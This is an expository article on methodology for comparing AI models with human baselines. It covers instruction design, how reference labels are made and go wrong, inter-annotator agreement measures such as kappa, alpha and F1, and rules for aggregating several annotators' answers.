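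The wording of the instructions may also have affected Nangia and Bowman's result on the task about grammatical sentences. They asked workers whether a native speaker of English had said each sentence, but the reference labels record whether linguists find it acceptable, which is a slightly different question. The crowdworkers scored almost five points lower than the linguistics students who had taken the test before. Nangia and Bowman attribute this gap to the students' expertise, but the wording could account for some of it.

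### An instruction that mainly affected precision

Poor instructions can lower precision and recall by different amounts. In *Identifying Reference Spans* (2017), Moraes, Baki and colleagues studied a task in which the annotator reads a sentence that cites a scientific paper and finds the sentences in that paper that it refers to. To see how far their program for this task was from human performance, they had three people do the task for 111 citing sentences from three test articles.

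Moraes and colleagues gave the annotators only minimal instructions, to avoid steering them towards the right answers. The annotators were told to choose one or more sentences, possibly including the title. Two of the three annotators sometimes chose more than ten sentences for a single citation. Moraes and colleagues argued that such a citation probably refers to the paper as a whole, so they replaced each of these long selections with the paper's title and recalculated the scores.

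| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1, original answers | 3.21% | 23.81% | 5.66% |
| Person 1, after the correction | 22.15% | 20.83% | 21.47% |
| Person 2, original answers | 7.84% | 47.62% | 13.46% |
| Person 2, after the correction | 13.00% | 38.69% | 19.46% |
| Person 3 (no correction) | 29.22% | 26.79% | 27.95% |
| Program | 12.91% | 25.60% | 17.17% |

The sentence counts explain why precision changed so much more than recall. The three articles had 168 correct sentences. Person 1 found 40 of them in about 1,250 selections, based on a precision of 3.21%. After the correction, 35 of this person's roughly 158 selections were correct. The number of selections fell by nearly 1,100, while the number of correct ones fell by five. Person 2 lost more recall because the long selections had contained more correct sentences.

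The correction also put all three people ahead of the program, which had a higher F1 than two of them with the original answers. Person 1's recall was close to the program's from the start, and their low F1 came from selecting far too much. A reader who saw only the first F1 scores might instead conclude that people are bad at finding what a citation refers to.

The corrected scores also have problems as a baseline. Moraes and colleagues chose the rule after looking at the answers, and a limit of five or twenty sentences would have given different scores. The people and the program also answered in different formats, since the program always returned exactly three sentences per citation. Telling people to choose at most three sentences, or the title if the citation concerns the whole paper, would have made the formats more similar without revealing any answers. A few practice items would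 have shown whether people understood the instructions.

### When only the people get training

Unequal preparation can also favour people. One such dispute concerns sentences with one clause inside another, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red". The reader has to connect "holds" with "man" and "are" with "keys", despite the other nouns in between.

The human scores in this dispute come from *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). Sixty-one Italian psychology students judged 540 sentences in two sessions. Each session began with 40 practice sentences, and after every sentence the students learned whether they had answered correctly. They made more mistakes on the inner verb than on the outer one, but did better than chance.

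In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four sizes of the language model GPT-2 on similar English sentences, checking whether each model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. The models got no instructions or examples. They made almost no mistakes when the inner verb came directly after its noun, but when three words such as "near the cabinet" separated the two, they did worse than chance for one combination of singular and plural nouns.

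Lampinen objected that this compared trained people with unprepared models. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, the students had learned what to pay attention to from instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had to continue a strange sentence without any hint of the task. Lampinen therefore put a few solved examples into the prompt of another language model, Chinchilla. According to Lappin, with just two examples, a version with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) matched people and beat them on the more complex sentences. A version with 70 billion parameters beat people on almost all sentence types. Lampinen noted that two examples contain less information than the students' instructions.

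Chinchilla is larger than GPT-2, so the examples may not account for all of the improvement. However, both versions of Chinchilla also did considerably better with eight examples than with two, which a difference between models can't explain. Lampinen's result refutes the general claim that models of this type can't handle such sentences, but it doesn't show whether GPT-2 could have handled them with examples.

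Even with examples added, some mismatches still put people at a disadvantage. The students saw one word every half second and couldn't look back, whereas a language model has access to the whole sentence so far. Letting the students reread would probably have raised their scores. Whether researchers should allow rereading depends on the claim they want to test, because memory matters in a study of how people process speech, but an editor checking a manuscript can look at the sentence again.

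The tasks and scoring also differed. The models chose between two verb forms, while the students said whether a sentence was correct. The students' error rate in the main analysis counted only the grammatical mistakes they missed, with false alarms counted separately, so a student who called every sentence incorrect would have had an error rate of zero. A fairer comparison would give the students the same choice between two verb forms, or report both their misses and their false alarms.

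### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, offers a general way to think about such disputes by distinguishing competence, which is what a person or system knows or can do, from performance, which is what it actually does on a particular test. A native speaker who accidentally says "swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim". Similarly, a model may have the ability that researchers wanted to measure but fail because of how they ran the test.

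Firestone describes three ways to make a comparison fairer, with examples from image recognition.

- **Limit the machine like a person.** Tiny changes to an image can make a model mistake a cat for a dog while people notice nothing. When Elsayed and colleagues created changes that had to work through a simulated human retina, the altered images also fooled people who saw them briefly.
- **Limit people like the machine.** Some models label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. These models have to pick from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, they agreed with the models more often than chance would predict.
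- **Give each side its own version.** People can often recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph but suddenly fail when the piece gets slightly smaller. Models didn't show this sharp drop on the pieces that researchers had selected for people, but they did on pieces selected for models.

Fairer testing doesn't always close the gap between people and models. Image models of the late 2010s had trouble telling whether two simple shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best model still performed at chance after a million. Because the images were simple and people and models chose between the same two answers, Firestone concludes that the difference was real. That conclusion applies to those models, not to current ones.

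One objection is that the distinction can excuse almost any failure. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute about puzzles in which the solver has to apply a change made in one string of letters to another string. Models did well with the normal alphabet but worse when Lewis and Mitchell shuffled it, which the two took as a sign that the models couldn't really reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. Millière and Rathkopf agree and treat counting as a separate skill. But people also have to keep track of positions to solve these puzzles, so a critic could reasonably call this part of the task.

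The best answer to this objection is to remove the supposed obstacle and test again. If a model that can run code solves the shuffled puzzles, counting was the problem. If it still fails, counting doesn't explain the failure. Lampinen's experiment was persuasive because Lampinen changed the preparation instead of only arguing that it might matter.

Another objection is that researchers may apply the distinction to people but not to models. Linguists often ignore people's slips when they describe what people know about grammar. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) questions whether it is right to ignore these slips and still count every mistake a model makes. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this bias "anthropofabulation", which means judging machines against an exaggerated idea of human ability. A measured baseline protects well against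 this bias because it includes people's mistakes. It no longer does so if researchers remove those mistakes afterwards, as Moraes and colleagues partly did, and leave the model's in.

The distinction matters less to a company deciding whether to use a model. The company needs to know how well the model and its annotators perform under the conditions in which they will work. Hidden competence is useful only if there is a practical way to bring it out. Adding two examples to a prompt takes little effort, so the company should test the model with them. If a model succeeds only after a specialist has spent weeks adjusting its prompt, anyone reporting the baseline should mention this, just as they should mention weeks of training for people.

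The answer format can hide competence too. Millière and Rathkopf describe experiments by Hu and Frank, who asked models which of two sentences was better English and also compared the probabilities the models gave each sentence. The probabilities often showed better knowledge of grammar than the explicit answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that models trained only to continue text may fail a test about other people's false beliefs because they can't answer in the required format, even when they give the correct ending a higher probability. For a baseline on practical work, though, the explicit answer is usually the relevant measure, because users don't see the probabilities.

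### Giving models the human guidelines

Many annotation projects write long guidelines and train their annotators to follow them, but researchers often test a model on the resulting labels with only a sentence or two of instructions. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (Kim, Islamaj and colleagues, 2025) tested giving the model the guidelines too. Experts had marked every disease name in 793 medical abstracts and sorted each into one of four categories. GPT-4o's answer counted as correct only if it marked exactly the same words and chose the same category.

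| What GPT-4o received | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the task | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Original human guidelines | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's own revision of the guidelines | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| A human expert's revision | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

To revise the guidelines, GPT-4o marked five sample summaries, compared its work with the reference labels and wrote a report on its mistakes. It then rewrote the guidelines, except in the last version, where the expert rewrote them. This resembles the training of human annotators, who also annotate a small sample and discuss their mistakes. The rise from 0.36 to 0.58 therefore reflects both the guidelines and an expert's help, and the original guidelines alone account for less than half of it.

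The guidelines raised GPT-4o's precision by 19 points and its recall by only four. GPT-4o could already find many of the diseases, so the guidelines mostly helped it follow the collection's conventions. When Kim and colleagues ignored the categories and accepted any overlap with the marked words, the F1 was 0.74 with the short description and 0.78 with the guidelines. Some conventions would be hard for anyone to guess. For example, "tumor" counts as a disease in this collection because the medical dictionary it uses lists the word as a synonym of "cancer".

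A follow-up with newer models, *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026), found a larger benefit. The original guidelines raised GPT-5's F1 on the same collection from 0.46 to 0.73, and the model's revisions to them raised it to 0.76. On two other medical collections, GPT-5 scored 0.80 and 0.74 without guidelines and gained only 0.05 and 0.02 with them. Guidelines seem to help most when a project's rules differ from what an informed reader would assume.

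These results matter for human baselines because the annotators in such projects have read the guidelines. In the disease collection, the lowest agreement between human annotators was about 0.8. GPT-5 appears to score far below that with the short description, but fairly close to it with the guidelines. The comparison is rough because agreement between annotators isn't a human baseline, but it shows how much leaving out the guidelines can distort a comparison between a model and people.

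Better guidelines can help people agree. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), three people and 13 models sorted political texts twice, the second time with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several of the newer models agreed with the people at similar levels, between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer guidelines. Identical guidelines can therefore put a weak model at a disadvantage, and researchers should try a shorter version before concluding that such a model can't do the task.

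*Thomson* (2026), a report on training language models, cites an analysis of human evaluation guidelines from leading language-research conferences and journals. The analysis found at least one flaw, such as ambiguous definitions or no rules for borderline cases, in 77% of the guidelines it examined. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) gives an example from a project on evaluative language. The project's guidelines didn't say whether to label opinions that a text only implies, and agreement was low for both people and models. Annotators also labelled whole sentences, so nobody could tell which words had led to a label. Asking them to mark those words would have made it easier to tell whether a disagreement came from the guidelines or from carelessness.

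### Which details to publish

Readers can't check any of this unless researchers describe the conditions. Among the 101 benchmark papers that Kang and colleagues reviewed, only one stated a time limit for its human participants and only one gave the screen resolution. A study with a human baseline should publish at least the following details.

1. The complete instructions for people and the complete prompt for the model, including the versions from before any trial run.
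2. The number of practice items, the feedback on them, the pass mark, and whether participants could see the correct answers before submitting their own.
3. The number of solved examples that the model had in its prompt, and whether it also trained on data from the same collection. On the Quora pairs, this information changes the meaning of the whole comparison.
4. The material and tools available to each side, such as the full document, web search, a zoom function or an AI assistant.
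5. The time limit and the time that people actually took, together with any limit on how much the model could write before answering.
6. The answer format, including the largest number of items or sentences that a participant could select.
7. Any correction that the researchers made after seeing the answers, with precision and recall before and after it.
8. Every remaining difference between the human test and the model's test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* already asks AI developers to report these differences.

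## How the reference labels are made and how they go wrong

Reference labels can favour either people or a model, even when both take the same test under fair conditions. The people who made the labels had limited time and attention, and their mistakes tend to raise the scores of test takers who make similar mistakes and lower the scores of those who don't.

### Ways of making reference labels

The cheapest way to make a reference is to use one expert's labels. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* treated a senior researcher's labels for 440 sentences from TED talks as the gold standard. The models did best when compared with that researcher's labels, while the 24 students who labelled the talks did not reach high agreement. The students may have been less skilled, but a single expert also has personal habits. A second expert's labels would have shown how many of the students' apparent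 mistakes were differences of opinion.

One expert's list can also be far from complete. In *From literature to biodiversity data*, two specialists marked information about insects and other arthropods in the same five documents. One marked 334 trait values and the other 218. If the shorter list were the reference, the first specialist's precision could be at most 218/334 = 65%, even if all the extra marks were correct. If the longer list were the reference, the second specialist's recall could also be at most 65%.

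A common safeguard is to have two people label every item independently and a third person settle, or adjudicate, their disagreements. *Identifying vulgarity in Bengali social media textual content* describes this procedure for 3,307 drama reviews, of which 213 went to the third annotator. Adjudication catches mistakes that only one annotator makes, but when both make the same mistake, the item never reaches the adjudicator. The wrong label then becomes the reference, so human test takers who make the same mistake are marked correct and a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong.

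Label makers can instead discuss the items until they agree. This lets them hear one another's reasons, although a confident or senior member may sway the rest. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested how well older software and two language models detect contradictions in privacy policies. They had no complete list of contradictions, so two of them checked each one the programs reported and discussed any they disagreed on. They counted borderline cases as false positives to avoid overstating the models' performance. This rule lowers precision more for programs that report more borderline cases. Their method can't measure recall because nobody searched for contradictions that all the programs missed.

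Pooling comes closer to measuring recall. Researchers combine the findings of all participants, and assessors judge the combined list. *Enhancing access to the Bibliome* reports on a 2004 contest in searching biomedical literature, in which 27 groups submitted 47 sets of results. For the first topic, the pool held 879 documents, and assessors judged 79 of them at least possibly relevant. Documents outside a pool usually count as irrelevant, so anything new that a later system finds counts as a false positive. A model would have the same disadvantage if the pool held only human findings. Adding the model's findings before judging begins removes this disadvantage, but everyone's recall will still look too high if all participants missed the same documents.

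Researchers can also insert errors into a text and keep a list of them, which makes recall on those errors easy to measure. Precision is harder, because the text may already contain errors that aren't on the list. If a text has 20 inserted errors and five original ones, a proofreader who finds all 25 gets a precision of 80%. The choice of errors can also favour one side. Small slips scattered through a very long document favour a model, which doesn't get tired. Errors that only show up in a diagram favour people if the model receives only the text.

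Some reference labels now come from models. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) uses a code-quality benchmark in which people scored 15 of the 54 items. The researchers tuned a model until its scores were within 0.3 of the human ones on average, then used it to score the other 39. They admit that the benchmark therefore mostly measures agreement with that model. A person taking such a test would be at a disadvantage against any model whose judgments resemble those of the scoring model. The researchers also had labels from professional contract reviewers, but their software reversed some of them during loading. Checking a few loaded labels against the originals would catch this kind of mistake.

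### What missing labels do to precision and recall

Suppose a text contains 100 real errors, but the reference lists only 80 of them. A detector that flags all 100 errors and nothing else has a recall of 80/80 = 100%, but its precision is 80/100 = 80% because the 20 errors missing from the reference count as false positives.

The effect on a less thorough test taker depends on which errors the reference leaves out. Suppose a person finds 60 of the 100 errors and raises no false alarms.

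| | True precision | True recall | True F1 | Measured precision | Measured recall | Measured F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that finds all 100 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 80% | 100% | 0.89 |
| Person, 48 of whose 60 finds are in the reference | 100% | 60% | 0.75 | 80% | 60% | 0.69 |
| Person, all of whose 60 finds are in the reference | 100% | 60% | 0.75 | 100% | 75% | 0.86 |

With 48 listed finds, the errors missing from the reference are unrelated to what the person noticed. If the reference contains a share *c* of the real errors, measured precision is then *c* times true precision, and measured recall stays about right.

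If all 60 finds are listed, the label makers and the person missed the same difficult errors. The person's precision stays perfect and their recall rises by 15 points, which shrinks the model's lead in F1 from 0.25 to 0.03. This case is probably closer to reality when the label makers and the test takers have similar training. Low precision combined with high recall is therefore a reason to check the reference before concluding that a model raises false alarms.

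Wrong entries in the reference lower measured recall. If the reference lists all 100 real errors plus 25 correct passages, a detector that flags exactly the 100 real errors has a precision of 100% and a recall of 80%.

Researchers can estimate how much everyone missed by labelling a random sample of the items that nobody flagged. *Garbage in, Garbage Out* gives a formula for this:

recall = *pr* / (*pr* + *u*(1 − *r*)),

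where *p* is precision, *r* is the share of items flagged, and *u* is the share of unflagged items that should have been flagged. Suppose a detector flags 100 of 1,000 sentences with a precision of 80%, and four of 200 sampled unflagged sentences turn out to contain errors. Then *u* is 2%, about 18 errors remain among the 900 unflagged sentences, and recall is 80/98 = 82%. Four sentences are few to base an estimate on, and the data would be compatible with a recall anywhere from about 64% to 94%. When errors are rare, a useful estimate needs a large sample.

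### Reviewing disputed items blind

The remedy for doubtful labels is to review them without knowing who gave which answer.

1. Collect the items on which the reference, the people and the model don't all agree, together with a random sample of those on which they do.
2. Hide the source of each answer, and put the answers in the same format and in random order.
3. Have at least two qualified people judge each item independently. They should not have made the labels or taken the test.
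4. Correct the labels, score everyone again, and publish the scores from before and after.

Reviewers who can see where an answer came from may defer to the official answer or be stricter with a model than with a colleague. Reviewers also check a sample of undisputed items to catch wrong labels that a test taker happened to match. If they look only at answers that the reference marks as wrong, their corrections can raise scores but never lower them.

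In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), an algorithm flagged items whose labels looked wrong, and five crowdworkers reviewed each one. They could choose the original label, the algorithm's predicted label, both or neither. The researchers counted the original label as an error if fewer than three of the five confirmed it, even when no other choice had a majority. The review covered only flagged items, so it couldn't find errors that the algorithm had missed.

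### Re-grading the physics benchmarks

Bad labels can account for most of a model's apparent failures. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (September 2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues examined why models scored poorly on well-known physics tests when working physicists found them capable.

For the main count, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol answered 502 questions from four benchmarks. The original graders, mostly automatic, rejected 250 of its answers. Physics PhD students then reviewed each rejected answer alongside the question, the reference solution and a preliminary review written by an AI. They classified each case as a benchmark error (the question or reference solution was defective), a grader error (the answer was right but the grader marked it wrong) or a genuine model error.

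| Benchmark | Rejected answers | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Three public-source sets together | 152 | 57 | 91 | 4 |
| Physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| All four | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

In the three sets drawn from public sources, benchmark and grader errors explained 148 of 152 rejections. Many of the mistakes were elementary. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the reference answer was written in the equivalent form √6*P*/18. One question asked for an electron's time of flight without giving a distance or a speed. For another question, the reference answer was −√2, although the question asked for a ratio of two quantities that can't be negative. The model's answer, 2 − √2, was correct.

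The review was not blind, since the students knew which answer was the model's and had read an AI's opinion of it. Two students reviewed 196 of the cases and chose the same explanation for 140, and a third review settled the other 56. In most of those 56, the students disagreed about whether the benchmark or the grader was at fault, and neither blamed the model. In 22 of the 56, one student did. Even if all 22 were counted as model errors, benchmark and grader errors would still account for at least 216 of the 250 rejections, or 86%.

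The rise in scores after correction needs more caution. On the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, the model's average rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after Ansari and colleagues dropped the 86 defective ones. But graders had rejected the model's answers to all 86. If it had scored zero on them, dropping them would by itself have raised the average to 82%.

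CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on the theory of solids and liquids, gives better evidence. Experts checked every question, whatever the model had answered, and were told to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution. They repaired 29 questions and dropped only one. The model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% under the same grading method. Each question had only one reviewer, so some repairs may be wrong.

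Ansari and colleagues didn't measure a human baseline. A physicist taking these tests would also lose points where the reference solutions are wrong, unless they had written those solutions themselves. A baseline from the question writers would therefore look nearly perfect and make the model appear much further behind than it is.

### Measuring agreement between annotators

Researchers often defend their labels by reporting inter-annotator agreement. The raw percentage of matching labels is misleading when one label is very common, because two people who choose it nearly every time will agree on most items by chance. The usual alternative measures suit different kinds of data.

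| Measure | Formula | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa (κ) | (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ), where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ the agreement expected by chance | Two people put the same fixed items into categories |
| Krippendorff's alpha (α) | 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ the disagreement expected by chance | More than two people, missing labels, or ratings on a scale, where 4 against 5 is a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5 |
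| Pairwise F1 | 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*), where both people marked *a* items and only one of them marked *b* or *c* | People mark things in a text, and nobody can count the places that both left unmarked |

For kappa and alpha, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) compares a model with people by adding the model to the group of annotators and calculating alpha for the mixed group.

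The Bengali reviews show how the measures differ. Both annotators called 592 reviews vulgar and 2,502 not vulgar. One annotator alone called another 160 vulgar, and the other alone called 53 vulgar. They agreed on 93.6% of reviews. Given how often each used the two labels, they would have agreed on 66.6% by chance, so kappa is (0.936 − 0.666)/(1 − 0.666) = 0.81. Pairwise F1 is 1,184/1,397 = 0.85.

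Pairwise F1 is the score one annotator would get if the other's labels were the reference. F1 is the same whichever annotator is the reference because, as *RLIMS-P* explains, swapping them only exchanges precision and recall. Those two values can differ considerably. When the annotator who flagged less is the reference, the other has a precision of 79% and a recall of 92%. Neither kappa nor F1 shows that one annotator flagged more than the other.

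Hripcsak and Rothschild showed in 2005 that kappa approaches F1 as the number of shared negatives grows. If *d* is the number of items that neither person marked, kappa for yes-or-no labels is

κ = 2(*ad* − *bc*) / [(*a* + *b*)(*b* + *d*) + (*a* + *c*)(*c* + *d*)].

When *d* is very large, only the terms containing it matter, and the formula for kappa reduces to 2*a*/(2*a* + *b* + *c*), which is F1. Evans (2025), in *F-measure*, illustrates this with *a* = 227, *b* = 31 and *c* = 50. F1 is 0.849 whatever *d* is, while kappa is 0.675 with 192 shared negatives. With 2,000 shared negatives, the same formula gives a kappa of 0.83. F1 is therefore a reasonable substitute for kappa when people mark names or errors in a long text, since the number of unmarked stretches is huge even if nobody can count them exactly.

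Kappa and F1 can differ a lot when there are fewer negatives. *Assigning factuality values to semantic relations extracted from biomedical research literature* reports a kappa of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.91 for the same annotations, 88% of which were labeled "fact". If a model had an F1 of 0.80 on this material, comparing it with the kappa would lead to the wrong conclusion that the model had beaten the agreement between annotators.

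Researchers often treat 0.8 as good agreement and 0.67 as tolerable, but these thresholds are only conventions. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) recommends considering the context when reading agreement as a sign of reliability. For example, agreement can be low because the questions have several good answers.

### Whether agreement is a ceiling for models

Many researchers have assumed that a model's score can't exceed the level of agreement between people. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, for example, is that this agreement is roughly an upper limit for a classifier. If this were true, a model that matched human agreement would have solved the task as well as anyone could.

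In *Inter-annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), Boguslav and Cohen looked for the origin of the claim that systems can't score higher than annotators agree with each other. They and a professional search service found several papers that asserted it, but none cited evidence. They also found 20 systems, in six papers, that scored above the annotators' agreement. For these systems, the median agreement was 0.75 and the median score was 0.84.

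Some of these counterexamples may be weaker than they look. Most compare a system's F1 with an agreement figure, and if that figure is a kappa for yes-or-no labels, it can never be higher than the F1 for the same labels. Boguslav and Cohen argue that the results aren't noise, since scores and agreement rose together across the 20 systems. But they had selected systems that scored above the agreement figure, which alone would tend to produce this pattern. A ceiling is also implausible for some of the tasks. One of the six papers was about detecting lies in court testimony. Whether a witness lied doesn't depend on what annotators think, and people detect such lies only slightly better than chance.

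Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided the problem of mixed measures by simulating two annotators. Each item had a number *x*, and each annotator who labelled it independently marked it positive with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Each annotator labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. They then trained a simple statistical model on the training labels. Over 100 runs, the annotators' F1 with each other averaged 0.58, and the model's F1 with them averaged 0.67. The corresponding kappas were 0.16 and 0.35.

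A model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other. Suppose two annotators independently label an item positive 80% of the time. They give the same label with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, but a model that always labels the item positive agrees with either of them 80% of the time. Both annotators' random slips lower their agreement with each other, while only one annotator's slips lower the model's agreement with that annotator. Noisy labels do limit a model's score, but in this example the limit is 80%, not 68%.

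Richie and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic. They gave the annotators different thresholds for saying yes, varied how consistent they were, hid some of the relevant information from the model, and sometimes made the model's answers noisy too. The model still beat the annotators' agreement with each other in 46 of 54 combinations. Different thresholds helped it, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than they were to each other. It did worse when it lacked information that the annotators had, especially if its answers were noisy. These results show that models can beat agreement, but 46 of 54 doesn't estimate how often real models do, because Richie and colleagues chose the settings so that some would go against the model.

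Agreement is still a rough guide to how hard a task is, and in the simulations it rose and fell with the model's score. But a model that scores above it isn't necessarily superhuman. In the example with the 80% annotators, the model scores higher only because it is consistent, and a person who always gave the more likely answer would do equally well. If most people share a misconception, that answer will be wrong.

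A fairer comparison scores the annotators and the model against the same adjudicated labels. Boguslav and Cohen mention one contest on clinical notes that reported how well annotators agreed with the adjudicator. A few systems exceeded this figure, while many more exceeded the agreement between annotators. This comparison still favors the annotators, because the adjudicated labels come partly from their own answers. Scoring new annotators would be fairer.

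### When informed people disagree

All of this assumes that each item has a right answer. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) argues that this assumption fails for many language tasks. Plank separates errors, such as lapses of attention, from plausible variation, in which people do their best and still differ. For example, when someone is asked whether everything is OK and replies that they are just mad at their agent, readers can reasonably take the reply as a yes or a no. Plank cites research on human judgments that found plausible variation in at least 20% of the data.

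A single reference label produces an odd human baseline for items on which informed people disagree. Suppose 60 of 100 people call a comment toxic. If the majority's answer is the reference, people score 60% on average and a model that outputs "toxic" scores 100%. The model looks superhuman only because its answer matches the more common opinion.

Plank recommends publishing every annotator's label and comparing models with the full distribution of answers. One measure for this is cross-entropy, −Σ *p* ln *q*, where *p* is the share of people who chose an answer and *q* is the probability the model gave it. Lower scores are better. For the comment above, a model that gives "toxic" a probability of 60% scores 0.67, and one that gives it 99% scores 1.85, even though both would pick the same label. Researchers can also set a human baseline for this measure by collecting answers from two separate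 groups and measuring how well one group's distribution predicts the other's.

Ying and colleagues also recommend comparing distributions and collecting about as many answers from the model as from people. They distinguish "human-level" performance, which means getting as many answers right as people do, from "human-like" behaviour, which includes similar doubts and mistakes. Their advice is about human-like behaviour, and they exclude tasks such as proving theorems, where copying human mistakes would be pointless.

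The study's own data contain both bad labels and real disagreement. The benchmark labeled the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as "unsupportive", but participants gave it an average of 69 on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive. Most participants leaned the other way, so the label is doubtful, at least for readers who see the remark without its context. On some items about irony, participants gathered at both ends of the scale and were confident in their answers, so no single label could represent them.

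The term "legitimate disagreement" could excuse vague guidelines and careless work. Ying and colleagues partly accept this objection, since people may give different answers because they understood a badly worded question differently. Researchers can check by giving annotators some of the same items again later. People who change their answers were probably unsure or inattentive, while stable differences between annotators suggest that they hold different views or read the question differently. Asking for reasons helps to tell these two apart. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) propose a statistical version of this check in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. Their model separates the effects of difficult items, individual annotators' biases and momentary noise, and tests whether one shared truth or several individual ones fit the labels better.

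Some researchers drop the items on which people disagree, so their results apply only to the easier part of the task. They could keep those items by reporting accuracy on the items with a clear answer and, on the contested ones, comparing the distribution of the model's answers with the distribution of people's answers.

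## Turning several people's answers into one human score

Once the reference labels are settled, researchers can score each annotator, but they usually want to report a single human score. The rule they use to combine annotators can change that score by tens of points, and some rules produce a score that no individual annotator achieved.

### Five rules for the same answers

Suppose three annotators answer two-option questions. Each gets 60% right, and their mistakes are independent, so a question that one gets wrong is no harder for the other two.

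| Rule | Human score | Who could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual: the mean of the three scores | 60% | One annotator picked at random |
| Majority vote: the answer that at least two people gave | 64.8% | A team whose members answer separately and then vote |
| Best individual: the highest of the three scores | About 64% on 100 questions | The strongest team member, with some luck |
| Best answer per item: right if anyone was right | 93.6% | A team with a leader who always recognises the right answer |
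| One person held out: how often one annotator matches another | 52% | A worker whose answers someone checks against a colleague's |

If three annotators each answer 60% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, the majority is right on 64.8% of questions. All three are right on 21.6% (0.6³), and exactly two are right on 43.2% (3 × 0.6² × 0.4). Five such annotators would reach 68.3%. Because larger groups gain more, a paper that reports a majority vote should also give the number of voters.

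If a company has one worker label each item, the average individual score is the right comparison for a model that might replace that worker. A majority vote suits projects that already pay several people per item. Comparing five people's vote with a single answer from a model gives the people an advantage. Researchers can reduce this advantage by taking the majority of five answers from the model, although those answers will often repeat the same mistake.

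The best individual's score is partly luck. The three annotators in the example are equally good, yet the highest of their scores on 100 questions would average about 64%. The person who got that score would probably fall back to 60% on new questions. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the best person on half of the questions and reporting that person's score on the other half.

To score the best answer per item, researchers use the answer key to find which annotator was right and count only that answer, which no real team can do. On two-choice questions, three people tossing coins would score 87.5% on average under this rule. The best-answer score isn't a human baseline, but it is useful as an upper limit on what a team could gain by discussing its answers.

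Scoring one held-out annotator against the others, as in the reading test SQuAD 1.1, measures agreement, and the result depends on what counts as a match and how many reference answers there are. In the example above, the held-out annotator agrees with both colleagues on 28% of questions and with at least one of them on 76%. If a match with any reference answer counts, a model that is right 60% of the time scores 88% against all three annotators. The held-out annotator is also right 60% of the time but scores 76%, because there are only two answers to match.

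SQuAD answers are stretches of text, so people can give good answers that differ by a word, and they rarely give the same wrong answer. This is another reason to think, as Declerck and colleagues do, that the rule underestimates human performance. SQuAD 2.0 instead used a majority vote over an average of 4.8 answers per question. The best models beat people by 8.3 points in exact matches on the first version and by 4.1 on the second. The new rule may partly explain why the lead was smaller, though the second version also added questions that have no answer.

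### Finding errors by vote or by pooling

Majority voting can lower the human score when the task is to find errors. Suppose each of three annotators independently notices any given error with probability 0.4. The probability that at least two notice it is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 35.2%, so a majority vote yields fewer errors than one person working alone. Taking the union, which keeps everything anyone flagged, yields 1 − 0.6³ = 78.4% of the errors.

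A real team can produce the union of everyone's flags because that doesn't require knowing which flags are right, as picking the best answer per item does. But the union also keeps everyone's false alarms. Suppose the text has 100 sentences with an error and 900 without, and each annotator wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones, or 45 sentences.

| | Errors found | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
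|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 40 | 45 | 47% | 40% | 0.43 |
| Majority of three | 35.2 | 6.5 | 84% | 35.2% | 0.50 |
| Union of three | 78.4 | 128.4 | 38% | 78.4% | 0.51 |

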